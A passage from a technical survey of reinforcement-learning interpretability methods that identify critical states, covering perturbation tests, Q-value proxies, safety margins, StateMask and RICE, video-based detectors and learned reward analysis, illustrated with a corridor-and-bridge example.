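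Whether the draw includes the policy's own action can affect a one-step ranking only if states have different numbers of actions. For example, a ten-action state with a loss of 3 ranks above the junction when the draw includes that action. When the draw excludes it, the ten-action state scores 3.3 and the junction scores 4, so the junction ranks higher.

The difference is larger over several steps. If the agent must deviate from its policy twice, starting at the junction, it always takes the detour and loses 4, so the analyst never learns how much an error on the bridge would lose. When the draw includes the policy's action, half of the runs reach the bridge and the average loss is 4.5. Including that action therefore tests more of the later states, but n random actions then produce fewer than n deviations on average. The choice doesn't matter for robots with continuous actions, because the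 chance of drawing exactly the policy's action is zero.

Grushin and colleagues also considered replacing the best action with the one that the policy rates worst. They rejected this because the policy's rating may be wrong, in which case the replacement does little harm and the state looks safer than it is. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's ratings may not reflect the failings that the analyst wants to measure.

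The adversary that Ciftci and colleagues use does not rely on the policy's ratings, because it learns by trial and error. If δ is the small disturbance it adds to the intended action a, the score is

C(s) = max over δ of F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a)

where F is a learned estimate that rises as failure becomes more likely. The training needs no saved states, which makes it practical on a physical robot. They trained adversaries on a real arm in 50 episodes for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging tape on a hook.

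### Scores that need no rollouts

Many agents output an estimated Q-value or a probability for each action. Several proxies estimate a state's importance from these numbers, without any simulation. The table shows four of them for the example map, calculated from the correct Q-values for the best policy.

| Proxy | Formula | Corridor | Junction | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | max Q − min Q | 0 | 4 | 10 |
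| Best minus average | max Q − mean Q | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance | average of (Q − mean Q)² | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Policy entropy | −Σ π(a) ln π(a) | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |

The entropy row is calculated for an agent that has two actions in every state and chooses each with probability proportional to exp Q. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the actions, so here a low value marks a critical state.

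All four proxies put the bridge first. With two actions this is no surprise, since best minus average is half of best minus worst, and the variance is the square of that half. They can disagree when there are more actions:

| State | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, two actions | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bridge, ten actions, one fatal | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Bridge, ten actions, one safe | 9 | 10 | 9 |

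A random action loses nine times as much on the last bridge as on the one above it, but the best-minus-worst and variance measures give both bridges the same score. Grushin and colleagues rejected variance as a definition of criticality for a similar reason. In their example, a random action loses about 190 points in a state with 21 actions and a variance of 1,814, but only 100 points in another state with a variance of 3,667.

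The best Q-value minus the average Q-value equals the one-step true criticality if the Q-values are correct and the policy takes the best action. The two differ for the agent that always takes the detour, since the proxy at the junction is still 2 but the true criticality is −2.

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) derives a version of this proxy from a task in which the agent receives a penalty η each time it chooses an action itself. Otherwise, a default policy, such as picking at random, acts without penalty. The "lazy gap" is the value of the best action minus the average value under the default policy, and the best strategy is to take control wherever the gap exceeds η.

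Jacq and colleagues include future fees when they calculate the gap. On the example map, with random actions as the default, the agent should take control on the bridge if the fee η is below 5. At the junction, the limit is about 1.33 rather than 2, because an agent that heads for the bridge incurs a second fee on it. For any fee between 1.33 and 5, the agent takes control only on the bridge.

They compared the lazy gap with two older measures in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The lazy gap highlighted picking up the key, passing through doors and reaching the treasure. Best minus worst, which they trace to Torrey and Taylor (2013), mostly reflected how close the agent was to the reward. Best minus second-best scored every state on the best route about the same. They compared the measures by how the maps looked and did not check them against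 measured losses. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) still give best minus worst as an example of how to label critical states.

The variance proxy comes from Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, who define state importance in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* as the reduction in the variance of the return once the action is known:

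Var(R | s) − Eₐ[Var(R | s, a)] = Varₐ[Q(s, a)]

The subtraction removes variation that the agent can't control. If every action in a state leads to the same coin toss between 0 and 10, the return has a variance of 25 but the state's importance is zero.

They drew actions uniformly at random and called the top 10% of states critical. In a maze of 121 cells split by a column of cliffs, the score peaked at the single gap in the column. They also used the scores during training, making the agent take the best action it knew 95% of the time in critical states. This cut the median time to learn the shortest path from 22,815 steps to 6,450. In Breakout, the critical frames were those in which the paddle had to move to reach the ball, not those in which it was certain to hit the ball whatever the agent did.

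Huang and colleagues tried both entropy and best minus average. Entropy is useful only if the policy stays random where the choice does not matter, and ordinary training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, which would make every state look critical. They therefore used a training method that rewards randomness. Even so, best minus average proved more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy without varying its behaviour. For example, if the environment caps movements at a limit, the policy can spread its choices over many values above the limit that all have the same effect. For language model agents, *CARL* (2025) treats high entropy, rather than low, as the sign of a critical state.

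### How closely the proxies track the measured loss

Grushin and colleagues compared proxies with true criticality in Pong and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. For each game, they trained one agent with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, and another with APE-X, which outputs Q-values. The Pong agents were close to perfect, while the BeamRider agents reached an intermediate level. The proxy was the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values for APE-X, and between the highest and lowest log probabilities for A3C.

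For each agent they collected 1,000 data tuples, one per episode. Each tuple holds the proxy value at one time step and the estimated true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They picked half of the time steps at random. High proxy values are rare, so they picked the other half to spread the proxy values evenly. Sampling only high-scoring steps would have missed dangerous moments with low scores.

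For the A3C agent in BeamRider, one random action had little effect unless the proxy was above 5. With 16 random actions, the loss was already noticeable at a proxy value of 1. But with four or fewer random actions, many steps had a true criticality near zero even at the highest proxy values.

In Pong, the relationship for the A3C agent was not even consistently upward. Grushin and colleagues found that the network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with proxy values between 4 and 8. The agent still won almost every point, so playing well evidently does not guarantee a good proxy. For the APE-X agent in Pong, 32 random actions often did less harm than 16. Some perturbations left the agent "confused", and it lost a second point after the random actions had ended. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

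In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They saved 500 states from simulated kitchen tasks, sampled several candidate movements from the policy in each state, and ran the simulator onward from every candidate to estimate its chance of success. They measured a state's importance as the best candidate's chance of success minus the average across candidates. Their proxy for this importance, which needs no rollouts, was how much the candidates differed in the network's internal representation.

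The rank correlation between the two was 0.493, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement, since the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The proxy still helped train a model that picks among the robot's candidate movements.

Park and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of importance, whereas Huang and colleagues treat certainty as one. A well-trained agent on the bridge proposes the safe action every time, so choosing among its proposals gains nothing, and the measure used by Park and colleagues would be close to zero. A random action there still loses 5. Disagreement among the policy's proposals identifies states where better selection could help, while best minus average identifies states where abandoning the policy would reduce performance.

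Proxies that cover every possible action have another weakness in robot tasks. Ciftci and colleagues found that variance and best minus average both missed the moment when the gripper lines up with the hammer. Both scores peaked later, during contact, where the Q-values changed most across arbitrary movements. These proxies also require accurate Q-values for movements the robot would never make. Weighting training data by each score gave an average success rate of 49.2% with variance and 46.0% with best minus average, both close to the 48.5% without weighting.

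### Safety margins

A supervisor may find a proxy value of 5 hard to interpret. Grushin and colleagues therefore convert it into a safety margin, defined as the largest n for which the loss c(t, m) stays within a tolerance ζ for every m ≤ n.

With a tolerance of 3 on the example map, the margin on the bridge is 0, because one random action lowers the return by 5. At the junction the margin is 1, because one random action lowers the return by 2 and two lower it by 4.5. The margin is 2 in the last corridor cell and grows by one with each cell further back, up to 6 at the start. It therefore shrinks as the agent approaches danger, even though a single random action in the corridor is harmless.

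Calculating exact margins during live operation would take too many rollouts, so Grushin and colleagues build a lookup table from the 1,000 tuples. For each number of random actions, they estimate the 95th percentile of true criticality at each proxy value. They then raise the curve wherever it dips, so that a higher proxy value never gives a larger margin. Given a proxy value and a tolerance, the table returns the largest tested number of actions whose percentile stays within the tolerance. The high percentile guards against moments when the proxy is low but true criticality is high. However, it also means that an inaccurate proxy makes the margins small even in safe situations.

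To check the percentiles, the researchers built the curves from one part of the data and tested them on 200 other tuples per agent. In the worst of 24 combinations of game, agent and number of actions, the limit held 93% of the time instead of 95%. A separate calculation allowed for a larger shortfall, of 8 to 10 percentage points, because only a few dozen tuples effectively support the estimate at any one proxy value.

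In BeamRider, the margins fell before the agent's ship was destroyed. Over 100 episodes with a tolerance of 1, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 actions overall, but it had fallen to 3.4 by four steps before destruction and to 2.5 by one step before. The APE-X agent's margin averaged 4.7 overall and was still 4.5 four steps before destruction. It then fell to 2.0 at the last step, so the drop gave much less warning.

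In the same game, as mentioned earlier, 47% of the A3C agent's losses occurred at the lowest 5% of margins. Grushin and colleagues checked whether the proxy value just before each loss was among the highest 5% of values across all episodes. This was true for only 22% of the APE-X agent's losses, compared with about 5% expected from an uninformative proxy.

These detections also depend on the proxy differing from true criticality. When the agent's own action destroys the ship, a random action would often do no worse, so the true criticality is low. The proxy can still be high because the network has learned that similar situations require a precise action. This is a false alarm by the formal definition, but it warns the supervisor that the agent is about to fail.

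## Perturbing many steps at once

Overriding one decision at a time can mislead when decisions depend on each other. Suppose an agent needs one key to reach a reward of 10, and it picks up two on the way. If an analyst makes it skip either key, it still has the other, and the return stays at 10. Each decision therefore scores 0, although the agent would lose the reward if it skipped both keys.

If the door needs both keys, missing either key loses the full 10. The two scores then add up to 20, twice the most the agent could lose.

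| Loss of return if the agent misses | First key only | Second key only | Both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both keys are needed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Grushin and colleagues override several steps in a row, but the two keys may be hundreds of steps apart. Averaging over every order in which the decisions can be restored, as the Shapley values described earlier do for features, would give each key a value of 5 in both cases. However, the number of combinations doubles with each extra step and exceeds a billion at 30 steps.

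Overriding a random selection of steps in each run takes less computation. If the agent misses each key independently with probability μ, missing the first one lowers the return by an average of 10μ when one key is enough and 10(1 − μ) when it needs both. At μ = 0.2, the scores are 2 and 8, so the spare key's score is no longer zero. However, the scores depend on μ, and at μ = 0.5 they are 5 in both cases.

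### Ranking states by failed runs

Pouget and colleagues use random selection in *Ranking Policy Decisions*. They borrow spectrum-based fault localisation, a debugging technique in which a programmer runs many tests and records which lines of code each test executed. Lines that ran often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones are the most suspicious. They replace lines of code with states and tests with runs of the agent. They call a state "mutated" in a run if the agent uses a default action there instead of its own choice.

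The main experiments use "repeat the previous action" as the default. The alternative is a random action, which the program draws once per state in each run and reuses if the agent returns to that state. The choice of default partly determines which states count as important. In a small grid world, states where the agent had to turn scored higher than states where it walked straight ahead, because repeating the last action does no harm on a straight path, while a random turn could.

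The analyst also needs a pass condition to sort runs into successes and failures. For CartPole, a run passed if the pole stayed up for all 200 steps. The technique works best with a balance of passes and failures, so Pouget and colleagues lowered the pass mark in the Atari games when too many runs failed. In Hero, the pass mark was 910 points, although the trained policy averaged 13,414. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking can miss decisions that matter only after the agent reaches the pass mark.

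The mutation rate is the probability of mutating a state when the agent first reaches it in a run. If it is too high, nearly every run fails, and if it is too low, many states are rarely mutated. Pouget and colleagues used 0.2 for the grid world and Atari, and 0.4 for CartPole.

Finally, the analyst groups similar states, because two Atari frames that differ by one pixel would otherwise count as different states. Pouget and colleagues shrank each frame to 18 by 14 grey pixels with coarse brightness levels. For CartPole, they rounded the four measurements and dropped the signs, which merges states where the pole leans left with states where it leans right. This works because the default action, repeating the last action, has the same effect on both sides. If the default were always to push right, it would help on one side and hurt on the other, and the merged score would hide the difference.

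Each run starts with no mutated states. When the agent reaches a new state, the program chooses at random whether to mutate it and keeps that choice for the rest of the run. The program therefore doesn't spend computation on mutating states the agent never reaches. A mutated run can also stray from the agent's usual route, so the ranking can include states the policy seldom visits. For example, the agent that always takes the detour on the corridor map would sometimes reach the bridge.

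Pouget and colleagues used 5,000 runs each for the grid world and CartPole and 1,000 for each Atari game. They capped Atari episodes at 600 steps. Computing a ranking took 10 to 36 minutes.

### From four counts to a score

For each state, the program counts the runs that visited it, divided by whether the state was mutated and whether the run passed. Suppose the counts for one state are:

| | Failed | Passed |
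|---|---|---|
| State mutated | 35 | 15 |
| State not mutated | 10 | 40 |

Mutating this state raises the failure rate from 20% to 70%. The program chose at random which runs to mutate, so the difference is due to the mutation, apart from chance variation.

Fault localisation has several formulas for turning such counts into a score. Two common ones are Ochiai and Tarantula. If mutated runs count as those that "executed" the suspect line, they give:

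Ochiai = 35 / √((35 + 10) × (35 + 15)) ≈ 0.74

Tarantula = (35/45) / (35/45 + 15/55) ≈ 0.74

Tarantula compares the share of failing runs in which the state was mutated (78%) with the share of passing runs in which it was mutated (27%). A state scores 0.5 if mutating it makes no difference. The two formulas agree here by coincidence.

The text of *Ranking Policy Decisions* uses the opposite labels, with "executed" meaning that the agent followed its own policy. Taken literally, these labels reverse the ranking. The state in the example would score 0.21 on Ochiai and 0.23 on Tarantula, below a state where mutation had no effect. The appendix does not settle which labels the experiments used, but the CartPole heat map described earlier ranks states in the expected order, which suggests that mutated runs were counted as "executed". Anyone reimplementing the method should check the direction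 of the ranking on a state whose importance is obvious.

Neither formula accounts for how many runs support a score. Ochiai gives its maximum of 1 to a state that appeared in only one run, if the state was mutated and the run failed. Pouget and colleagues also use Wong-II, which subtracts the number of mutated runs that passed from the number that failed. It gives 20 in the example, but only 4 for a state with the same failure rates and a fifth of the visits, so it gives higher scores to states with more evidence.

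The counts do detect the spare key. With a mutation rate of 0.2, the agent would miss the first key in about 200 of 1,000 runs, and about 40 of those would fail because it also misses the second. Each key scores about 0.45 on Ochiai, compared with 0.09 for an irrelevant state. The ranking does not show that one key can replace the other. An analyst would have to look at pairs of states to learn that.

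Interactions also appear when an analyst starts with the default action everywhere and restores the policy's decisions one by one. Pouget and colleagues found that performance did not always improve as they restored more states. Suppose the default action on the corridor map takes the detour at the junction and the fatal exit on the bridge. With the default everywhere, the agent earns 6. Restoring only the junction decision sends the agent to the bridge, where the default action ends the run with 0.

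In large environments the ranking is incomplete, because the runs don't visit every state and any unvisited state gets the lowest possible score. In the Atari game Boxing, 75% of the states the agent encountered in later tests had not appeared during the ranking.

Pouget and colleagues also used a CartPole ranking to compare a strong policy, which averaged a reward of 200, with a weaker one that averaged 97. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in 80% of the highest-ranked tenth of states. The researchers suggest that a policy learns to make the most important decisions correctly first, and that the two policies differ mostly in lower-ranked states.

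### Training a network to find harmless steps

A fixed mutation rate treats all states alike, so many runs fail because of one obviously critical decision and provide little information about the others. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network to find a combination of steps at which the agent can act randomly without affecting its expected return.

At each step, this mask network receives the state and outputs the probability of "masking" the step, which means replacing the agent's action with a different, random one. The agent being explained never changes, so the mask network can treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. The analyst needs the agent's observations and actions but not its value estimates. The critical steps are those the trained network is least likely to mask.

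The objective is to minimise the gap

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected discounted return. A network that never masks anything achieves a gap of zero and explains nothing, so Cheng and colleagues require a minimum average masking rate, c. The network then has to find the steps where masking does the least harm. On the corridor map, it would start with the five corridor cells.

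The absolute value makes this hard to optimise. An algorithm could push the masked agent's return up when it is below the original and down when it is above, but it might overshoot in both directions and never settle. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit how far each update can go. If the original agent scores 10 and the masked agent currently scores 7, any new score from 7 to 13 leaves the gap no larger than before. In general, the upper limit is twice the original return minus the current masked return. Each update maximises the estimated return of the new mask, subject to three constraints:

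1. The estimated return stays below the upper limit by a small margin.
2. The average masking rate is at least c.
3. The new masking probabilities stay close to the old ones, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The third constraint is needed because the estimate comes from runs with the old mask, which say little about a very different one.

The algorithm enforces the first constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which weights the penalty for exceeding the limit. It starts at 0, rises when the estimated return is above the limit and falls when it is below. Updates push the masked agent's return up while λ is less than 1 and down once λ exceeds 1. The second constraint becomes a bonus of w times the average masking probability, and a standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), handles the third by clipping large changes.

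Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap cannot grow if each update strictly limits the largest change at any state. The working version limits only the average change, so the guarantee is approximate. The proof also assumes that the masked agent starts with a lower return than the original. If the original scores 10 and the masked agent 12, the new score would have to be at least 12 and at most 8, which is impossible. The algorithm can still recover, because λ rises until the updates push the return down. Across ten games, the final gap averaged about 5% of the original agent's return and reached 15% in the card game DouDizhu, the highest of the ten.

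In five of those games, Cheng and colleagues set w to 0, so the training objective no longer rewarded masking. Varying w made little difference to test scores in the two games where they tried it. But without the bonus, the result may depend on how often the network happened to mask at the start of training.

### Mistakes, cancellation and spare keys

Measuring the gap in both directions lets StateMask find an agent's mistakes. The agent that always takes the detour has a return of 6. Masking the junction sends it over the bridge for a return of 10. This gap of 4 pushes the network to leave the junction unmasked and mark it as critical. A network trained only to maximise the return would mask the junction and label the agent's one mistake unimportant. Cheng and colleagues tried this simpler version on weaker agents in four games. The masked agents outperformed the originals, but the rankings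 were less accurate because they could miss the steps that led the original agents to lose.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad decisions in the same run can cancel out under this objective. Suppose an agent chooses between boxes worth 2 and 6 on two occasions. It takes the 2 first and the 6 second, for a total of 8. Masking both choices gives 6 and then 2, which is also 8. The gap is zero, so the network can mask both and label both unimportant. Masking either one alone would change the return by 4, so testing one step at a time would find both decisions. Because the objective compares average returns, gains in some episodes can also hide losses in others.

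A different problem arises when the agent needs only one of two keys. The network can mask either pick-up without lowering the agent's reward, provided that it leaves the other unmasked, so its choice may vary from one training run to the next. The random mutations used by Pouget and colleagues would give the two keys similar scores. If the agent needs both keys, StateMask has to leave both pick-ups unmasked.

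### Paying the network to mask

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, replace the constrained optimisation with a simpler reward. At each step, the mask network receives

R′ = R + α·m

where R is the task reward, m is 1 if the network masks the step and 0 otherwise, and α is a fixed bonus. The network maximises the total. A larger bonus makes it worth masking more costly steps. On the bridge, masking pays only if the bonus is above 5, the same threshold as for the fee in lazy-MDPs.

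This objective has no absolute value, which is safe only if masking can never improve the return. RICE assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of action a, meaning Q(s, a) minus the expected return from following the policy in s. Then

η(masked) − η(original) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[p(s) × Ā(s)]

where p(s) is the probability of masking state s, Ā(s) is the average advantage of a random action there, and E averages over the states that the masked agent visits, with later visits discounted. Under the assumption, Ā(s) is never positive, so the masked agent cannot beat the original. Maximising its return is then the same as closing the gap.

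The detour agent violates the assumption, since a random action at the junction gains 2 on average. RICE would mask the junction and miss the mistake. Cheng and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because a trained policy should perform much better than a random one, but a policy that does better overall can still do worse in particular states. RICE's objective closely resembles the version that gave worse rankings for weak agents in the StateMask experiments, and RICE is intended for agents whose training stalled before they reached the best policy.

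In RICE's own tests, its rankings were about as accurate as StateMask's, so the assumption may cause little trouble in practice. Training the mask network took 16.8% less time on average, because the algorithm no longer had to estimate the returns needed to update λ.

RICE uses the ranking to improve the agent. It starts some training episodes from the most critical state of a sampled run and the rest from the normal starting point, and it adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state. Starting every episode from a critical state worked less well than using a mixture, because the agent overfitted to those states.

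### Masks for several agents

StateMask can explain one agent in a group by holding the others fixed. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives every agent its own mask network and lets the agents share what they find. Each network outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy if the number is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise.

Maliha and Hougen's stated goal is to minimise the average absolute difference between masked and unmasked returns. This is stricter than StateMask's objective, because gains in one episode cannot make up for losses in another. They cannot train on this goal directly because each masking decision is binary, so they instead penalise the squared difference between the average mask output and 0.5. This penalty controls only how much the network masks, so any information about which states matter has to come from further terms for preserving reward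 and fidelity, which the paper mentions without giving formulas.

The agents send each other lists of states to avoid repeating perturbations. The paper is inconsistent about which states go on the lists. The main text describes states where the agent acted at random, while the appendix describes states with mask values above 0.5, where the agent followed its policy.

MAGIC-MASK trains the policies and masks together, so the random actions help shape the policies that the masks are supposed to explain. Explaining a finished agent requires a different method. The shared lists also may not reveal how agents' decisions interact. In the Pong experiments, each agent played its own copy of the game, so sharing could speed up the search, but there were no joint decisions to find. Detecting the importance of a football pass that matters only if a teammate then shoots well would require perturbing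 both players in the same game. Maliha and Hougen tested up to four agents and assumed perfect communication between them.

### Working from recordings

All these methods need new runs. When only recorded episodes are available, the usual approach is to train a model to predict the return from a recording and then find which steps the prediction depends on.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, need only the recorded states, actions and rewards. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, first encodes each state and action. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then reduces each step to a single number, f. It takes into account similarities between individual steps and between whole episodes. The last layer predicts the return as a weighted sum:

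predicted return = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The weights indicate how important each of the T steps is. In the basic version, they are the same for every episode, so step 40 gets the same weight wherever the ball is. To explain a particular episode, an analyst can look for steps that correlate strongly with the top-weighted ones. Another version uses a small network to set separate weights for each episode.

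Guo and colleagues considered two simpler designs. One trains an ordinary predictor and explains it afterwards, but many explanation methods approximate the predictor with a simpler model, which introduces errors. The other puts adjustable attention weights on the input steps, but those weights may not reflect what later layers use. Placing the weights in the last layer ties them directly to the prediction, but because the recurrent network has memory, a high weight on one step may still reflect something that happened earlier.

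Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, use even less information. Their Deep State Identifier needs only video frames and returns, with no record of the actions. One network predicts the return from a video. A second, the detector, gives each frame a value between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the frame by that value, so low-scoring frames fade out. The detector's training combines three terms:

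- The predictor should still get the return right from the masked video.
- The mask values should be small overall, so that few frames remain.
- The predictor should do badly when the mask is reversed and only the discarded frames remain.

Liu and colleagues tested these terms in a grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The detector marked every frame as critical when it used only the first term, and none when it used the first two. With all three, its labels matched human labels fairly well, scoring 80% on F1, which penalises both missed frames and false alarms.

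The detector also picked up a dependence between steps. Its average score for frames just before or after opening an ordinary door was 81 if the agent already had the key and 67 if it did not. Opening the door mattered more to the final result once the agent had the key.

### What recordings leave out

A frame can predict the return even if no decision there affects it, as the distances on the road signs predicted the length of the vehicle's trip. In recordings of several agents on the corridor map, a frame at the goal indicates a return of 10 and a frame on the detour indicates 6, so a predictor could rely on both. If all the recordings came from the best policy, every return would be 10 and the predictor would have no differences to learn from. If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, its recordings contain no direct evidence of what another action would have done.

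A masked video also has no true return to compare with the prediction, because no agent ever produced that sequence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the predictor to generalise from complete videos to masked ones.

States missing from the recordings are the hardest case. If an agent always takes the detour, the recordings contain no frames of the bridge. A trained detector would still score a bridge frame, but only by extrapolating from other places.

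Liu and colleagues trained a detector on recordings of one Pong policy and used it to choose 30 frames at which to disturb the actions of policies it had not seen. For policies trained from different random seeds, this lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, while choosing the frames at random lowered it by 63 points and using a detector trained on recordings from several policies lowered it by 85. For policies with a different network architecture, the drops were 40 points with the single-policy detector, 50 with random frames and 77 with the multi-policy detector.

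## Finding the states a learned reward function depends on

When an agent fails at its task, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward function was wrong or the agent never learned to maximise it, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) points out. Perturbing the learned reward function directly helps an analyst tell these two faults apart.

### From preferences to rewards

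People usually give their preferences by choosing between two short clips. The reward model gives every state a score, and a clip's return G is the sum of its scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the two returns into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B))

The probability that a person chooses A depends only on the gap between the returns. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 in favour of A gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

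Suppose clip A leads by 2, and one of its states has a reward of 1.5. Deleting that state cuts the lead to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. This may look like a test of how much the state contributes in context, but because the return is a sum,

G(A) − G(A without s) = r(s)

Deletion therefore measures only the state's own reward, which the analyst could read directly from the model. The change in probability is even less useful for comparing states across pairs, because it depends on the other clip. If A's total reward exceeded the other clip's by 6, deleting the same state would only lower the probability from 0.998 to 0.989.

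The state's own reward also contains an arbitrary constant if people compare only clips of equal length. Adding 1 to every state's reward raises both returns equally, so every preference probability stays the same. But the deleted state's reward is now 2.5, so removing it turns A's lead of 2 into a deficit of 0.5, and the probability that A is preferred becomes 0.38. Replacing the state with a fixed reference state instead keeps the clip's length the same, so the constant cancels out.

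### Different rewards, same best policy

Rewards can also move from one state to another without changing what the agent should do. In potential-based shaping, a designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for states that end the episode. The reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a complete run, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The total reward of every run from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(start). Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policy therefore stays the same, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that so does the ranking of all other policies. Single moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward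 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that no policy can increase its total shaping reward by repeating the loop.

The table shows three versions of the reward on the corridor map, without discounting. The second and third are shaped versions of the first.

| Move | Reward at the end | Reward for progress | Penalty for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five moves along the corridor | 0 | 2 | 0 |
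| Junction to bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction to detour | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bridge to goal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge to fatal exit | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| End of detour | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Total by the best route | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total by the detour | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Total by the fatal exit | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The best route scores 4 more than the detour and 10 more than the fatal exit in every version. But ranking the moves on the best route by reward puts the goal first in one version and the corridor first in another. In the version with penalties, every move on that route has a reward of zero.

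*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that comparisons of complete runs cannot distinguish such versions, even with unlimited data, but that comparisons of fragments can. For example, a fragment containing one corridor move earns less reward than a fragment containing the last move to the goal in the first version (0 against 10), but more in the second (2 against 0). The proof assumes that people compare every possible fragment, including fragments of different lengths, and make mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

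People may not judge clips by summed reward. *SP3O* (2026) gives the example of a task with a goal, where people may prefer the clip that ends closer to the goal even if both clips earned the same reward. It also describes a 2022 proposal by Knox and colleagues that people judge each action by its advantage, or how much better or worse it is than following the policy. On the corridor map, the advantages under the best policy equal the numbers in the last column. A reward model trained on such judgements would tend towards those numbers, whatever reward the people had in mind.

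Shaped versions of a reward function can stop being equivalent if the environment changes, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues. For example, a reward model might learn the junction penalty as "subtract 4 for turning left". If someone swapped the two exits, the model would penalise the turn towards the bridge.

More information from people can narrow the choice of reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people to label the reasons for each preference and trains the model to predict those labels too. Verma and Metcalf instead add an assumption about which states matter. They train a network to predict the next state, and treat earlier states as important if the network gives them high attention weight in that prediction. They then push each state's reward towards its share of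 the clip's predicted return. On some simulated robot-arm tasks, this method reached 80% success with as little as half the usual feedback.

The method builds its importance scores into the reward, so the finished reward function can't serve as independent evidence that people cared about those states. The targets are also crude for clips that contain both a success and a mistake, because attention weights are never negative and every state in a clip therefore gets a target with the same sign.

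### Learning a weight for every state

Zhang and Kashima train a reward function that produces its own importance scores. An encoder first turns each state s into a list of numbers, e(s). A weighting network reads that list and outputs a single weight, w(s). A reward vector θ, the same for all states, then converts the list into a reward:

R(s) = w(s) × (θ · e(s))

Here θ · e(s) means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A state with a weight w(s) of 0.5 and a product θ · e(s) of 3 has a reward of 1.5. The return is still the sum of these rewards, and a state's importance is the absolute value of w(s).

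The framework assumes that only a few states in a clip decide a preference. Training therefore minimises the Bradley-Terry error plus two penalties:

total loss = preference error + λ₁ × Σ|w(sₜ)| + λ₂ × Σ(w(sₜ) − w(sₜ₊₁))²

The first penalty pushes weights towards zero unless they help explain the preferences. The second makes neighbouring weights similar, because events such as an approaching enemy last several steps.

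In early experiments with both penalties at full strength from the start, nearly all the weights ended up close to zero. Zhang and Kashima suggest that a new network's outputs already lie near zero and the penalties hold them there. They therefore raise λ₁ and λ₂ steadily from small values, so that the network first learns to fit the preferences and the growing penalties then remove the states that aren't needed for that fit.

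They tested the framework on 17 datasets, nine from Atari games and eight from simulated robots. For each dataset, they cut 750 clips of 60 steps from 250 recorded runs and formed 5,000 pairs of clips. A program, rather than people, generated the preferences from the true rewards using the Bradley-Terry model, so the tests cannot show how well the framework works with people who judge clips differently.

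For BeamRider, Zhang and Kashima took the state with the largest absolute weight in each of 60 clips and inspected it together with its neighbours. They judged about 75% of these states to be critical. The largest group, 25% of all 60 states, showed the loss of the agent's ship, and another 16.7% showed the agent firing with enemies present. The rest were not critical. The ship was flying through open space in 11.7% of the 60 states and firing into open space in 5%, and in 8.3% the only visible event was the screen flickering.

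The model may have given the flicker high weights because the screen also flickers when a ship is destroyed. It had apparently learned a sign of the event along with the event itself. It also gave high weights to the moment when the number of lives dropped, although the moment of the missile's impact would have been more useful. The second penalty may add to both errors, because it is smaller for high weights that are next to other high weights.

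The 75% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Zhang and Kashima judged the states themselves and did not report how many randomly chosen states, or states with the largest rewards, would have passed the same inspection. In a game full of enemies, almost any selection of states could score highly.

To check that the extra structure did not hurt performance, they compared agents trained on the learned rewards with agents trained on an ordinary reward model that simply adds up state scores. The table shows average true returns for six of the datasets, with standard errors over five repetitions.

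| Dataset | Weighted model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
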